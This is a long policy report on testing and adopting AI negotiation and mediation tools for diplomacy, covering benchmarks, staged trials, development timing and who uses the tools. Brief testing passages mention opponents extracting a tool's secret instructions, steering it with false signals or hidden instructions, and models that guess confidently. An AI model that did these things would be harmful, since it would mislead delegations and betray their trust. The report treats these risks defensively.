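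Increasing the smaller of the two sides' gains can reduce the joint gain. In an earlier variant of the example, A would have 60 points and B would have 10 without a deal. The package worth 80 to A and 50 to B therefore gives A a gain of 20 and B a gain of 40, for a joint gain of 60. Equal gains would raise A's gain to almost 26 but lower the joint gain to about 51. The builder should report both the joint gain and the smaller gain and let the governments choose.

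Average joint gain should include failed talks, counted as zero. If Vaccaro and colleagues had looked only at completed deals, dominance would have seemed a better strategy than it was. Builders should also ask parties about their priorities both before and after talks. When Hale and Gratch had sellers restate their priorities after the dispute, the average correlation with their first answers was only 0.58. Joint gain may therefore be rather different when calculated from the later answers.

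None of these columns includes anyone outside the talks. Suppose A settles its border with B, then moves its troops from there to its border with C. C is worse off, and the people living in the territory that changed hands may be too, but A and B still score 100 percent. Two governments could get that score by dividing a third country between them. Builders should list the absent parties that a deal affects, estimate how each would fare compared with no deal, and ask them where possible. They should report those effects separately, because a single total could hide a severe loss for C behind a large gain for A and B.

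### Why use a tool that isn't on your side?

A foreign minister's job is to serve one country, so a minister may see no reason to reveal that country's real priorities to a system that gives equal weight to a rival's interests.

One reply is that the minister gives up very little, because the delegation can keep its own preparation tools and can still refuse any package. Governments accepted the acid rain and seabed models, neither of which belonged to a delegation, on much the same terms. But those models needed data about power stations and mines, which is far less sensitive than a ranking of what a government would trade away.

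Another reply is that greedy tools hurt their own side, but the evidence for this is mixed. Dominant agents in the MIT contest ran into deadlocks, but Liu and colleagues' buyer got past its deadlocks and went on claiming value. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, found that the agents with the highest gains made aggressive proposals that other players frequently rejected. A player in a trading game can make another offer after a rejection, but states can't always do that, especially if the rejected offer was an ultimatum.

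The most practical reply is to have tools that openly serve one side also search for joint gain. When a minister asks how a draft could better reflect the national position, the tool could return two versions, one that gains at the other side's expense and one that leaves the other side no worse off. The minister can choose either, but the other government is more likely to sign the second. This approach doesn't require the minister to be generous or to trust a neutral operator.

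These replies are weakest for a state strong enough to dictate terms. If A can already impose the 80–50 package, it would lose 15 points by accepting a neutral tool's 65–65 proposal. The 80–50 package is Pareto-optimal too, so a tool on A's side could find no further joint gain, though it might still help A make better threats. A neutral tool is much more useful at a conference of many states, where no single government can impose a text.

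## Testing a tool before diplomats rely on it

Joint gain was easy to calculate in the three-issue example because the figures for both sides' priorities were invented. Nobody has those figures in real talks, which is one of several reasons a ministry will struggle to tell whether a tool is any good.

### Why diplomacy is hard to test on

Pozniak and Sania recommend checking the steps of a negotiation tool's work, since nobody can verify the outcome beforehand. A programmer can run a coding assistant's program to see whether it works, but a delegation that signs a ceasefire on a tool's advice has no comparable test. Even if the ceasefire holds, nobody learns whether a better one was available, and if it collapses two years later, the cause may be a bad clause or an unforeseen election.

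Records of real talks would make the best test material, but governments guard them closely, and the parties were often bluffing. Counterparts also adapt to the tool. If they notice that it treats every repeated demand as firm, they will start repeating demands, and a tool that passed its tests in March may fail in June even if its code hasn't changed. Suppliers also update their models, and test questions leak into training data, so a model may score well only because it was trained on the answers.

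Leaders are already using AI models. ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, a 2026 call for better foreign-policy tests, mentions that Sweden's prime minister asks them for second opinions and that Germany's chancellor is trying them on draft legislation. Company employees can learn a model's weak spots on unimportant work, but, as ChinaTalk points out, nobody has comparable experience using models for strategic decisions.

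### Twelve papers out of 79,954

To find out how much testing researchers had published, Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers from 2018 to April 2026. Software searched the titles and abstracts for terms related to AI, evaluation and statecraft. Pozniak and Sania then classified the 1,370 most promising papers with help from language models and checked the most important labels by hand.

Only 12 papers, about 0.015 percent, dealt directly with foreign-policy AI. Seven used games such as Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. The other five covered real statecraft, including military decision support, wargames, escalation, ethics in international events, and the disputed territories that Li and colleagues asked models about. Judging by their titles, none of the five tested a tool that helps two sides reach a deal.

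The true number is probably higher than 12. The list omits a CSIS benchmark that clearly belongs on it and that Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in the paper. They checked 500 papers that the keyword search would have excluded and found no misses. That is reassuring, but even if those 500 were a random sample, the miss rate could still be about 0.6 percent, which would mean some 470 misses among the remaining papers. Governments may also have secret tests. But even a few hundred papers would be very few, given that mistakes in this field can start wars.

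Pozniak and Sania have four complaints about the existing tests:

1. They are too simple. Many reduce success to one or two numbers, such as price, or offer multiple-choice answers. They rarely measure whether an agreement lasts.
2. Researchers have no common public data from real diplomacy, so they rely on games.
3. The tests mostly ignore trust, emotion and cultural sensitivity. Developers who train models to do well on them may end up with tools that treat diplomacy as haggling.
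4. Each study defines success in its own way, so nobody can compare a score for trade talks with one for a ceasefire.

### What three benchmarks measure

The trials of AI mediators with human participants used a few everyday disputes. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range by simulating the parties. AI agents searched the web for real disputes in eight fields, including international ones, and turned them into 40 role-plays. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played every party, each with its own hidden priorities. The researchers kept only disputes that ended in deadlock three times in a row without a mediator. They then varied the parties' bargaining style, number, history, temper and culture, which gave 15 conditions and 600 conversations for each of eight AI mediators.

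The main score, *consensus gain*, is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes. If the parties reach a consensus of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 without help and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 33 percent. The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4 percent and the worst 15.7 percent. The average across all eight mediators was 41.3 percent for disputes over transactions but 22.2 percent for international ones, so a tool's success in transaction disputes is weak evidence that it will help diplomats.

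Reacting quickly when talks started going badly didn't help much. The two fastest mediators had two of the lowest average gains. Every mediator also did 19 to 64 points worse when the parties were competitive, as a mediator between rival states should expect them to be.

Yun and colleagues measured only consensus, so a mediator that talked one party into a deal below its reservation point could still score well. All the conversations were in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded them, though its grades correlated closely with those of two human experts (0.82). The eight mediators were mostly small or open models, so today's strongest models might do considerably better.

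Agreement is also a poor goal if nobody can carry out the terms. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), AI agents run six invented countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets over five simulated years. A program checks each signed deal and carries it out as far as exporters' production allows. If a country that makes 80 units promises 60 to each of two partners with equal priority, each receives 40. An index then combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and the supply of critical goods.

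| Agent | Proposals accepted | Economic index | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Simple rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| Language model with memory of the talks | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| Language model that learns from the results of past deals | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to a deal's value. Their results support the weaker claim that it understates the differences between agents, since the five agents rank in the same order on both measures. The agent that learned from past deals got 85 percent of proposals accepted, compared with 75 percent for the plain language model, but it met 71 percent of its trade targets, compared with 44 percent for the plain model.

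Kong and colleagues say the benchmark isn't meant to model real diplomacy. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. Kong and colleagues also chose the weights in the index themselves, and different weights might change the ranking. The program automatically carries out valid agreements, which removes much of the commitment problem. A ministry could still borrow the basic idea by running a draft deal through a simulation before counting it as a success.

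CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests the advice a model gives before bargaining starts. It has 400 expert-written scenarios, divided equally among escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state wants to overturn a border treaty, and the model must choose between accepting the border and sending troops into the disputed area. Swapping in different countries produced 66,473 questions.

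This research found that some models favour force much more than others, and recommend it more often to Western countries than to Russia or China. The results also depended on which answers the models could choose from. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked warlike when it could only choose whether or not to use force, but it usually chose to threaten force when that was an option. The smaller of two Llama models chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models.

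These scores show which way a model leans but can't show whether its advice was good, because the scenarios have no agreed right answers. A model that never recommends force would look very peaceful but might give terrible advice to a country under attack. The 2025 test was in English and mostly about states, so it provides little evidence about advice on armed groups. Jensen and colleagues kept most of the questions secret so that future models could not train on them.

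### Guessing

A tool should tell users when it can't answer a question. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question. The rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported November rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Other models may guess less. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Google's model was the least likely to make things up.

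The 59 percent rate is the share of questions the model guesses on among those it can't answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose a delegation asks 100 questions and the model can answer 80 correctly. It will guess on about 12 of the other 20 and decline to answer 8, so the delegation gets 92 answers, of which about 12 are wrong. The wrong answers may look exactly like the correct ones. Access to the right documents should reduce the number of guesses, but a ministry would have to measure this on its own files.

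### A task card for a ceasefire clause

Pozniak and Sania want to test models on narrow tasks taken from real foreign-policy work, rather than rank them by how good they are at diplomacy. Each task is described on a *task card*, which specifies the task, the human's role and the scoring. The card also separates what testers can check directly from what experts must judge and what nobody can settle. Some critics object that benchmarks oversimplify political judgement. Using narrow tasks partly addresses this objection by leaving the judgement to officials.

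One of Pozniak and Sania's suggested tasks is reviewing draft language. Suppose A and B are negotiating a ceasefire, and the draft contains this article:

> **Article 4.** (1) A and B shall cease all attacks within 48 hours of signature. (2) A shall withdraw its heavy weapons at least 20 km from the line of contact within ten days, and B may do the same. (3) Monitors shall inspect both withdrawals under Article 9. (4) Either side may respond to a violation with appropriate measures.

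A card for this article could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Find errors, gaps and conflicts in Article 4. Do not judge whether the ceasefire is wise. |
| Input | The full draft, its definitions and timetable, A's mandate and notes from the last session. |
| Output | A list of flags. Each quotes the exact words, cites any conflicting passage and explains whose obligations are affected. A separate list gives missing information. |
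| Human role | A named lawyer for A accepts or rejects each flag and signs the review. The tool can't edit the draft. |
| Planted errors | "May" in paragraph 2 should be "shall". The timetable allows 14 days, not ten. Article 9 is about prisoners, and inspections are in Article 8. The definitions limit "attacks" to regular forces, so allied militias could keep fighting. |
| Deliberate ambiguity | The notes show that both sides chose "appropriate measures" because they couldn't agree on anything more precise. The tool should explain the possible readings and leave the words alone. |
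| Missing fact | The file has no map of the line of contact. The tool should report this and not guess where the line runs. |
| Scored directly | Planted errors found, false alarms, accuracy of quotations, and whether the tool reports the missing map. |
| Scored by experts | Two treaty lawyers rate the explanations without knowing whether a person or the tool wrote them. |
| Not scored | Whether Article 4 would keep the peace. |
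| Comparison | Lawyer alone, tool alone, and lawyer with tool. |

The militia loophole should count for more than the wrong cross-reference, because a side could use it to keep fighting. Testers should also include articles with no planted errors, since otherwise a tool could score well by flagging everything.

One article is too few for a fair comparison. Suppose the ministry prepares 20 articles with 60 planted errors in total. Each lawyer reviews half of them with the tool and half without, and different lawyers get different halves, so that nobody sees the same article twice. The average results might look like this:

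| | Of the 51 errors the tool finds | Of the 9 errors the tool misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Tool alone | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Lawyer with tool | 46 | 2 | 48 |

With the tool, the lawyers catch 48 errors instead of 42, but they catch only two of the nine errors it misses, down from six without it. They seem to be reading less carefully because they expect the tool to find everything. If the militia loophole is among those nine errors, the delegation may be worse off with the tool. The ministry should also test having the lawyers finish their own review before they see the tool's flags, which might solve this.

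### Replaying old talks

A tool that passes its task cards can move on to longer cases. Testers could give it the file from a past negotiation up to a certain date and ask it to predict what each side will do next. ChinaTalk suggests replaying the Cuban missile crisis, or checking whether a model would have predicted the split between China and the Soviet Union better than American intelligence did. The main problem, as ChinaTalk points out, is that the models' training data covers these events.

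In one experiment it describes, researchers at Rutgers and the University of Michigan used GPT-3.5 to simulate a version of 1914 in which Austria-Hungary doesn't declare war over the archduke's assassination. Some form of the First World War broke out every time. This could be because the war had deeper causes or because the model was repeating history from its training data, and the second explanation is hard to rule out.

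A model can often recognise a famous case from its details even after testers remove the names. Testers should ask it to identify the case and drop the case if it succeeds. The model is less likely to know obscure files, or files that an archive released after its training ended. Testers can also change an important fact. If they rewrite the 1931 customs-union file so that Austria's banks don't need French money, and the tool still predicts that Austria will give in for a loan, it is probably recalling what happened instead of using the file.

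The ministry should stop the project if the tool does well on the original files but predicts the altered ones no better than junior officials with the same documents.

### Exercises with retired diplomats

Tests on old files can't show how people react to a tool, so in the next stage retired diplomats negotiate invented disputes, some with the tool and some without. Because the organisers write the secret instructions for both sides, they know the reservation points and can calculate the joint gain. The opponents should face the same tool several times and get a reward for exploiting it, because a real adversary would study how it behaves. For a mediation tool, at least one team should lie about its priorities.

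A dozen exercises won't show whether the tool modestly improves the chance of a deal. Even Hale and Gratch's trial, with about 50 disputes in each group, was too small to show that. But exercises can expose serious faults, and the diplomats can explain in interviews afterwards what went wrong. The interviews can also cover some of what Pozniak and Sania say tests ignore, such as whether the tool made the other side less trusting.

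The project should stop if opponents can repeatedly get the tool to reveal secret instructions, or can steer its advice by feeding it false signals. It should also stop if teams with the tool accept deals below their reservation points more often than teams without it. A repaired version should go through the exercises again from the start, with new opponents.

### A silent run beside real talks

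Next, the tool works on a live negotiation, but the delegation doesn't see its output. It runs on the ministry's machines with the same documents the delegation has. A separate team stores the tool's forecasts and draft reviews, and officials write down their own forecasts at the same time.

The team can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the tool gives a 90 percent chance that B will accept inspections and an official gives 60 percent. If B refuses, the tool scores 0.81 and the official 0.36. One forecast proves very little, but an average over 50 or more would show whether the tool is overconfident.

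The ministry needs a rule for emergencies. If the tool finds a real loophole the day before a signing, it would be absurd to withhold the finding for the sake of the experiment. One named official should have the power to warn the delegation, and the team should record that the delegation received the warning.

The tool should not advance beyond the silent run if its forecasts are worse on average than the officials', or if any of the files leave the ministry's network. It should also be stopped if it gives even one piece of advice that would have done serious damage and that the delegation's usual checks would not have caught. Even if the tool passes, the silent run can't show how the other side would have responded to its advice, because nobody acted on it.

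### Low-stakes use

Finally, diplomats can use the tool where mistakes would be easy to fix, such as on the technical annex of a customs agreement that both sides expect to sign. A lawyer still checks everything. The ministry should keep planting errors in drafts, and a colleague should be ready to remove any the lawyer misses before a draft is sent out. If lawyers catch fewer errors than they did before they had the tool, the ministry should withdraw it.

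The ministry should also stop the trial if staff start using the tool for work it hasn't been tested on. Jensen and colleagues consider this the main risk of AI in foreign policy. Good results on customs annexes don't show that a tool can advise well in a crisis, so each new use needs its own task cards and trial.

The ministry should retest the model on the task cards whenever its version changes, before anyone uses the new one. The rate of guessing in OpenAI's models fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra but was higher again with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a newer model can be more likely to guess when it lacks an answer. The contract should therefore forbid the supplier from changing the model without notice. Otherwise a delegation could go into a session relying on a version that nobody in the ministry has tested.

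## Choosing which tools to build before a crisis

Working through task cards, exercises, a silent run and low-stakes use could easily take a ministry a year or two, while a crisis may last only weeks. In 1914, one month passed between the archduke's assassination and Austria's declaration of war on Serbia. So someone has to start on a tool long before anyone knows what the crisis will be about. Because money and staff are limited, they also have to choose which tool to start with and decide whether some can wait until AI models improve.

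### What a ministry can't hurry

Agencies can often get software faster than they can prepare to use it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government has to increase its use of AI before AI-driven problems arrive. Even with faster purchasing, agencies would have to train staff, hire and vet specialists, and update complex and sensitive systems.

Getting funding is slow too. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that the American budget process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year. An agency that wants money for a tool in October 2028 has to start planning around April 2027. Hiring is also slow, particularly for jobs that need a security clearance.

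Government records are often sensitive, and many are still on paper. To replay old talks as a test, a ministry has to find the files, decide who may see them, and ask the participants, some of whom will soon retire, what the notes mean.

The other side's trust may take the longest to build. The acid rain model took 11 years to lead to a signed protocol, partly because IIASA had to check data with each country and negotiators were slow to accept unequal cuts. A government that first hears of a mediation tool during a crisis has no such experience with it and may reasonably suspect a trick.

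A ministry could still adopt a tool in a hurry, but Pozniak and Sania point out that states can't sensibly beta-test during a crisis. Vaintrob expects agencies under pressure to skimp on testing and security. Even in calmer times, Brookings found that over 85 percent of the high-impact AI uses that federal agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about managing risks.

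Even if outside developers kept a finished tool in reserve, a ministry would still have to approve it, buy it and learn to use it during the crisis, which might take as long as building its own. Vaintrob suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow. For diplomacy, a few people who already had security clearances and had rehearsed with the tool would be a cheap fallback.

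### A few months' head start

According to Forethought's article on AI tools, companies will eventually build most valuable applications. Extra effort might speed up obviously profitable ones by only weeks or a few months, but neglected ones by many months or even years.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in their article that getting a tool slightly sooner can matter because AI is changing so fast. Suppose a dangerous new weapon will be possible in 24 months, and a tool for verifying a ban on it will be ready in 26. Speeding up the tool by three months would let governments agree, before anyone had the weapon, on a ban they could check. This is an example of *differential development*, which means speeding up risk-reducing technology relative to risk-increasing technology. A single group can often speed up a useful tool, whereas delaying a harmful one more often requires wide agreement.

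The article describes four ways to speed up a tool's development. The first is to supply data and ways to grade performance. A good benchmark gives developers a target and lets them train systems automatically, which the article says would help with negotiation tools. It also suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting data directly, and ChinaTalk's contest takes roughly this approach. But a bad benchmark speeds up development of the wrong tools, such as mediators that push for agreement whatever the terms.

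Another way is to improve the *scaffolding*, meaning the software around a model that feeds it documents, splits up its work and checks its answers. The next generation of models may make this work pointless, but it can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical time or helps people collect good data sooner.

As AI takes over more research, progress on each application will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets. Many systems also give better answers when they can use more computing power. A project could ask an AI company or a government to promise in advance to provide computing power to a neutral mediator, with equal amounts for each side's delegate.

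The last way is to remove barriers that have little to do with AI. A team can improve the interface, build a trusted name, add privacy technology, or help institutions prepare. This looks like the most useful of the four for diplomacy, because the delays come from getting clearances and data and building trust.

### The case for waiting

The best argument against starting now is that general models may soon do what a specialised tool does. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed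 this length doubling every four months, and the update finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. At the original rate, the length would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months between the start of a budget process and the start of the fiscal year. Brookings warns that an AI pilot started today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

The estimate of the trend's speed seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent, but the task lengths were much less certain.

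The trend's implications for diplomats are less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. A ministry's work is probably more like those companies' messy internal tasks than like a benchmark.

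METR also tested judgement, which matters more in diplomacy than coding does. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. But newer models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests that judgement is improving too, so anyone who builds a tool around a current model's weaknesses will probably have to rebuild it.

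Some parts of a tool will last longer than others. In 2024, Ma and colleagues built their tool for humanitarian negotiators on GPT-4o. A current model probably needs few of the instructions that made GPT-4o work as intended. But the negotiators would still want a table of options and risks that leaves the decision to them, and the observations of their work in 18 cases are still useful to a designer. Developers using a stronger model would also still have to obtain a ministry's archive and permission for the model to read it.

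Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, note that deep learning made older translation software obsolete. They recommend aiming for gains in the near future, or investing in things like good datasets that stay useful when the model changes. In their main article, they also say that when AI will soon do a job cheaply, leaving that job for later can be sensible.

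The other argument for waiting is that companies will build whatever sells. If a charity pays for a contract-negotiation assistant, the charity may only displace a company that would have made one anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agree that this happens, but think the market can take a year or two to adjust. They suggest choosing work that companies have little reason to do, or that depends on people and so will be slow to automate. Getting officials from two hostile governments to try a tool together fits both descriptions.

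The Cooperative AI Foundation gives priority to work it thinks is unlikely to happen without its support. By that standard, a general negotiation app would be a poor choice. A public set of test cases from old treaty talks would be better, because companies could all use it but couldn't charge much for it.

The rule is sensible, but it mainly concerns whether a tool will exist, and what matters in a crisis is when it will be ready. In its sketches of coordination technology, Forethought predicts that diplomats will adopt such tools more slowly than businesses do. A company might sell a good mediation tool to law firms for years before any foreign ministry could use it. It would then be worth paying to adapt that tool for secret documents, even though the market had produced the original.

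### How ready each tool is

The table compares the tools for use between governments. The entries for translation and preparation are based on the trials described earlier, and those for the other tools draw mainly on Forethought's sketches. The judgements about stage are rough.

| Tool | What present models can do | Reliability and security needed | Market | Who must consent | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
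| Written translation and comparison of texts | Good first drafts, but they can lose tone and deliberate ambiguity | A linguist's check, and the ministry's own machines for secret drafts | Large | One ministry | Ready, with checks |
| Preparation | Search documents, map public positions and raise objections | A source for every claim, and secure storage | Large for general assistants, small for treaty work | One ministry | Ready for narrow tasks |
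| Settlement design | Draw out priorities and suggest terms, while an ordinary program scores packages | Correct scores, and strict protection of each side's priorities | Likely in business | One ministry if used alone, every side if shared | Pilots |
| Mediation | Interview people and draft joint texts | Neutrality that both sides can check, and resistance to lies and hidden instructions | Good in business | Every side, and usually a human mediator | Pilots |
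| Arbitration | Read agreements and reason about simple disputes | Proven fairness, and a way to judge conflicting evidence | Good in business | Every side, in a binding agreement | Pilots in business, research for states |
| AI delegates | Bargain in low-stakes settings | Loyalty to the principal, and security that isn't possible today | Good in business | Each government, and whoever runs the mediator | Research for high stakes |
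| Confidential verification | Early prototypes and simple audits | Very high reliability, and no leaks | Weak | The inspected state and its counterpart | Research |

Translation and preparation tools are ready for the tests in the previous section because one ministry can start alone, and its staff can catch mistakes before the other side sees them. The tools require no major invention, and a small team could begin work next month using public documents.

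Mediation and shared settlement-design tools need pilots because nobody knows how delegations will behave when they have real instructions and reasons to lie. Forethought suggests that builders of mediation tools start with meeting preparation, such as drafting an agenda and picking out the points that people need to discuss in person. This should worry participants less than a tool that proposes decisions. The chair of a regional fisheries meeting could try it without asking any government to reveal the worst deal it would accept.

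Arbitration is harder than it looks because, as Forethought notes, current systems aren't equipped to handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events. Forethought therefore recommends starting with disputes that happen entirely online. That would exclude the typical dispute after a ceasefire, which is about who fired first and where each side may have its own video.

Verification needs the most research. In Forethought's design, two sides jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads one side's records, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and tells both sides its conclusions and whether it had good access. Its operator then deletes the data. The inspected state could give the auditor a complete set of fake records, so Forethought suggests building a prototype that tries to detect whether its surroundings are real or counterfeit.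 It also suggests researching whether two parties in a room with a computer could confirm exactly what code the computer is running. Legal and financial audits might be early uses.

A tool's readiness is a poor guide to whether a foundation should pay for it. Companies already have good reasons to improve translation, and a ministry can pay for the checks. Verification is years from serious use, but it could help with commitment problems where one side could cheat in secret. Forethought expects it to need large early investments, while the benefits would be spread widely, so private companies are unlikely to pay for enough of it. A ministry should probably start near the top of the table and a foundation nearer the bottom.

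### What six months might be worth

A rough calculation shows how much a project might achieve. All the figures are invented. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of a crisis in which a certain tool could help, and a project brings the tool forward by six months. The tool would have arrived anyway, so the project makes a difference only if the crisis comes during those six months, which has a chance of about 5 percent. Suppose there is then a 20 percent chance that negotiators use the tool, and a 5 percent chance that using it improves the outcome. The chance that the project improves the outcome of a crisis is

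0.10 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

That may still be a good investment. If the project costs $1 million, the joint fund's maximum per project, it breaks even when the better outcome is worth $2 billion. Preventing a war could easily be worth more, but settling a customs dispute usually wouldn't be.

Nobody should take the exact result seriously. If each of the three probabilities could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anything from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 74. The calculation is more useful for seeing what happens when a project changes one of the factors:

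| Project | Crisis in the time gained | Negotiators use the tool | Use improves the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 5% | 20% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tool works twice as well | 5% | 20% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tool arrives a year early | 10% | 20% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Delegation already uses it every week | 5% | 60% | 5% | 1 in 667 |
| No ministry has approved it | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 40,000 |

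A project can have almost no effect on the chance of a crisis. It can improve the tool, but much of that improvement will come from general models anyway. The chance that the tool is used in a crisis varies far more than either. In the table, this difference makes the familiar tool 60 times as valuable as an equally good one that no ministry has approved.

The same preparation can also save time. Suppose a good enough model will arrive in January 2028 whatever anyone does. If a ministry waits until then to arrange secure machines, sort its files and train its staff, and this takes 18 months, it can start using the model in July 2029. If it has done all that beforehand and needs only three months to test the model, it can start in April 2028, 15 months earlier, without any faster software. With a 60 percent chance of use, the result improves to about 1 in 270.

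So it makes sense to wait for better models while getting everything else ready for them. The ministry should set up its system so that it can replace the model without rebuilding the rest. It will have to pay for upkeep even if no crisis comes, because staff leave and each new model needs testing. Ordinary work can justify some of that cost, since the system saves a small delegation hours of reading every week, a benefit not included in the calculation. That weekly use is also the most likely way to raise the chance of use from 20 percent to 60.

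## Who would adopt the tools, and what stands in the way

Many diplomats and aid workers already use AI every week, but mostly for drafting and summarising. Very few have a tool made for bargaining.

### Large foreign ministries

US State Department staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, so a chatbot that helps with drafting has obvious appeal. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) invested $18.2 million to bring AI tools into the department's secure systems. TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that the department's chatbot reached 62,000 employees in two years and that users save an average of two hours a week. If all 62,000 saved that much, the total would exceed 6 million hours a year, but the fund projects savings of nearly 2 million hours for 2026, perhaps because many of them rarely use the chatbot.

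The department offers its negotiators less support. Slunkin reported in December 2025 that diplomats were using AI to prepare briefing books, study their counterparts' biographies and test their own arguments, but had to teach themselves much of this. He recommended that the department set up a lab to simulate negotiations.

Some diplomats have already built their own tools. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski 2026) describes a six-hour hackathon at which ten teams of diplomats built ten usable tools, including chatbots for negotiation training, without developers. The negotiation aid that ADST is testing won a hackathon in 2025. Such tools suit their users because the users made them, but American diplomats change posts every few years, and a tool may fall out of use when its maker leaves.

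Other ministries also started with work easier than bargaining. According to Slunkin, Britain's Foreign Office uses a language model to draft replies to routine consular emails, and Germany's foreign ministry built a dashboard that scores every country's risk of violent escalation within a year. He also gives a rare example of officials using AI on an actual settlement. In late 2024, Ukrainian officials and unofficial go-betweens tried a CSIS platform to compare minimal and ambitious deals before formal talks.

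### Small delegations

Foloppe (2025), in *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, interviewed diplomats from six small missions to the UN in Geneva: Andorra, Barbados, the Central African Republic, Latvia, Malta and Nauru. Missions like these have five or fewer diplomats, who often have to choose between simultaneous meetings. The interviewees used AI mainly to summarise documents and draft speeches. One used AI to assess a resolution, then co-signed it.

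Five of the six said their governments couldn't develop their own model, and three of those hoped to rely on a regional one, such as an EU model. Some left names out of what they typed into chatbots. One was convinced that ChatGPT was safe enough and sometimes gave it sensitive information to save time. Only two of the six thought AI would reduce the imbalance between large and small delegations, but all six saw uses for it.

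Only about a fifth of the missions that Foloppe approached agreed to an interview, and diplomats who like AI may have been more willing to talk about it. Even so, small missions seem to be the easiest users to attract, though they also seem to be the hardest to protect.

### Mediators, aid workers and peace organisations

Mediators at the workshop that Atalan and colleagues describe felt the most pressure from scattered information and the number of actors they had to deal with. Their teams are often small and lack secure analytical support. So they probably want help reading through information before help with proposals.

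The UN has tried a more ambitious tool, which Slunkin describes as a simulation of Israeli and Palestinian societies built by the start-up CulturePulse. Each simulated person has more than 80 traits, and a diplomat can close a simulated border and watch how people react. Earlier versions for Northern Ireland and South Sudan reportedly matched real outcomes with over 95 percent accuracy, but that figure means little unless we know which outcomes were used.

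Training has begun too. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026) advertises a course for staff of bodies such as the UN, the African Union and the EU. Miloš Strugar, a UN mediation adviser who co-founded the centre that offers the course, says resolving conflicts takes "superior human intelligence".

The largest surveys cover aid workers in general. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025) surveyed 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories, of whom 93 percent had used AI and 70 percent used it daily or weekly. A second survey brought the total to 4,268 responses. According to Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly*, fewer than one in ten respondents worked for an organisation that had widely integrated AI, and 54 percent thought AI had led to better decisions. People interested in AI are probably more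 likely to answer a survey about it, so these figures may be too high.

There is less evidence about humanitarian negotiators. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 summer programme on AI in negotiation that drew over a hundred of them, from organisations such as Médecins Sans Frontières and the Red Cross. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* reports interviews with 13 experienced negotiators, who wanted help analysing cases and thinking creatively but worried about confidentiality and bias.

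IFIT (2026), a private peace organisation, tested six general-purpose chatbots on scenarios from Mexico, Sudan and Syria, conflicts it knows from its own work. Their average score was 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier, and the best, ChatGPT, scored 47. A tool designed for mediators might do better, but these scores give peace organisations good reason to limit chatbots to drafting and research for now.

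### Climate and trade negotiators

In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn to try an AI system for preparing their positions. It generated questions, pointed out views they had overlooked and combined their answers as they worked. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that 91 percent of participants discovered something they would otherwise have missed, and that coordination time fell by 60 percent.

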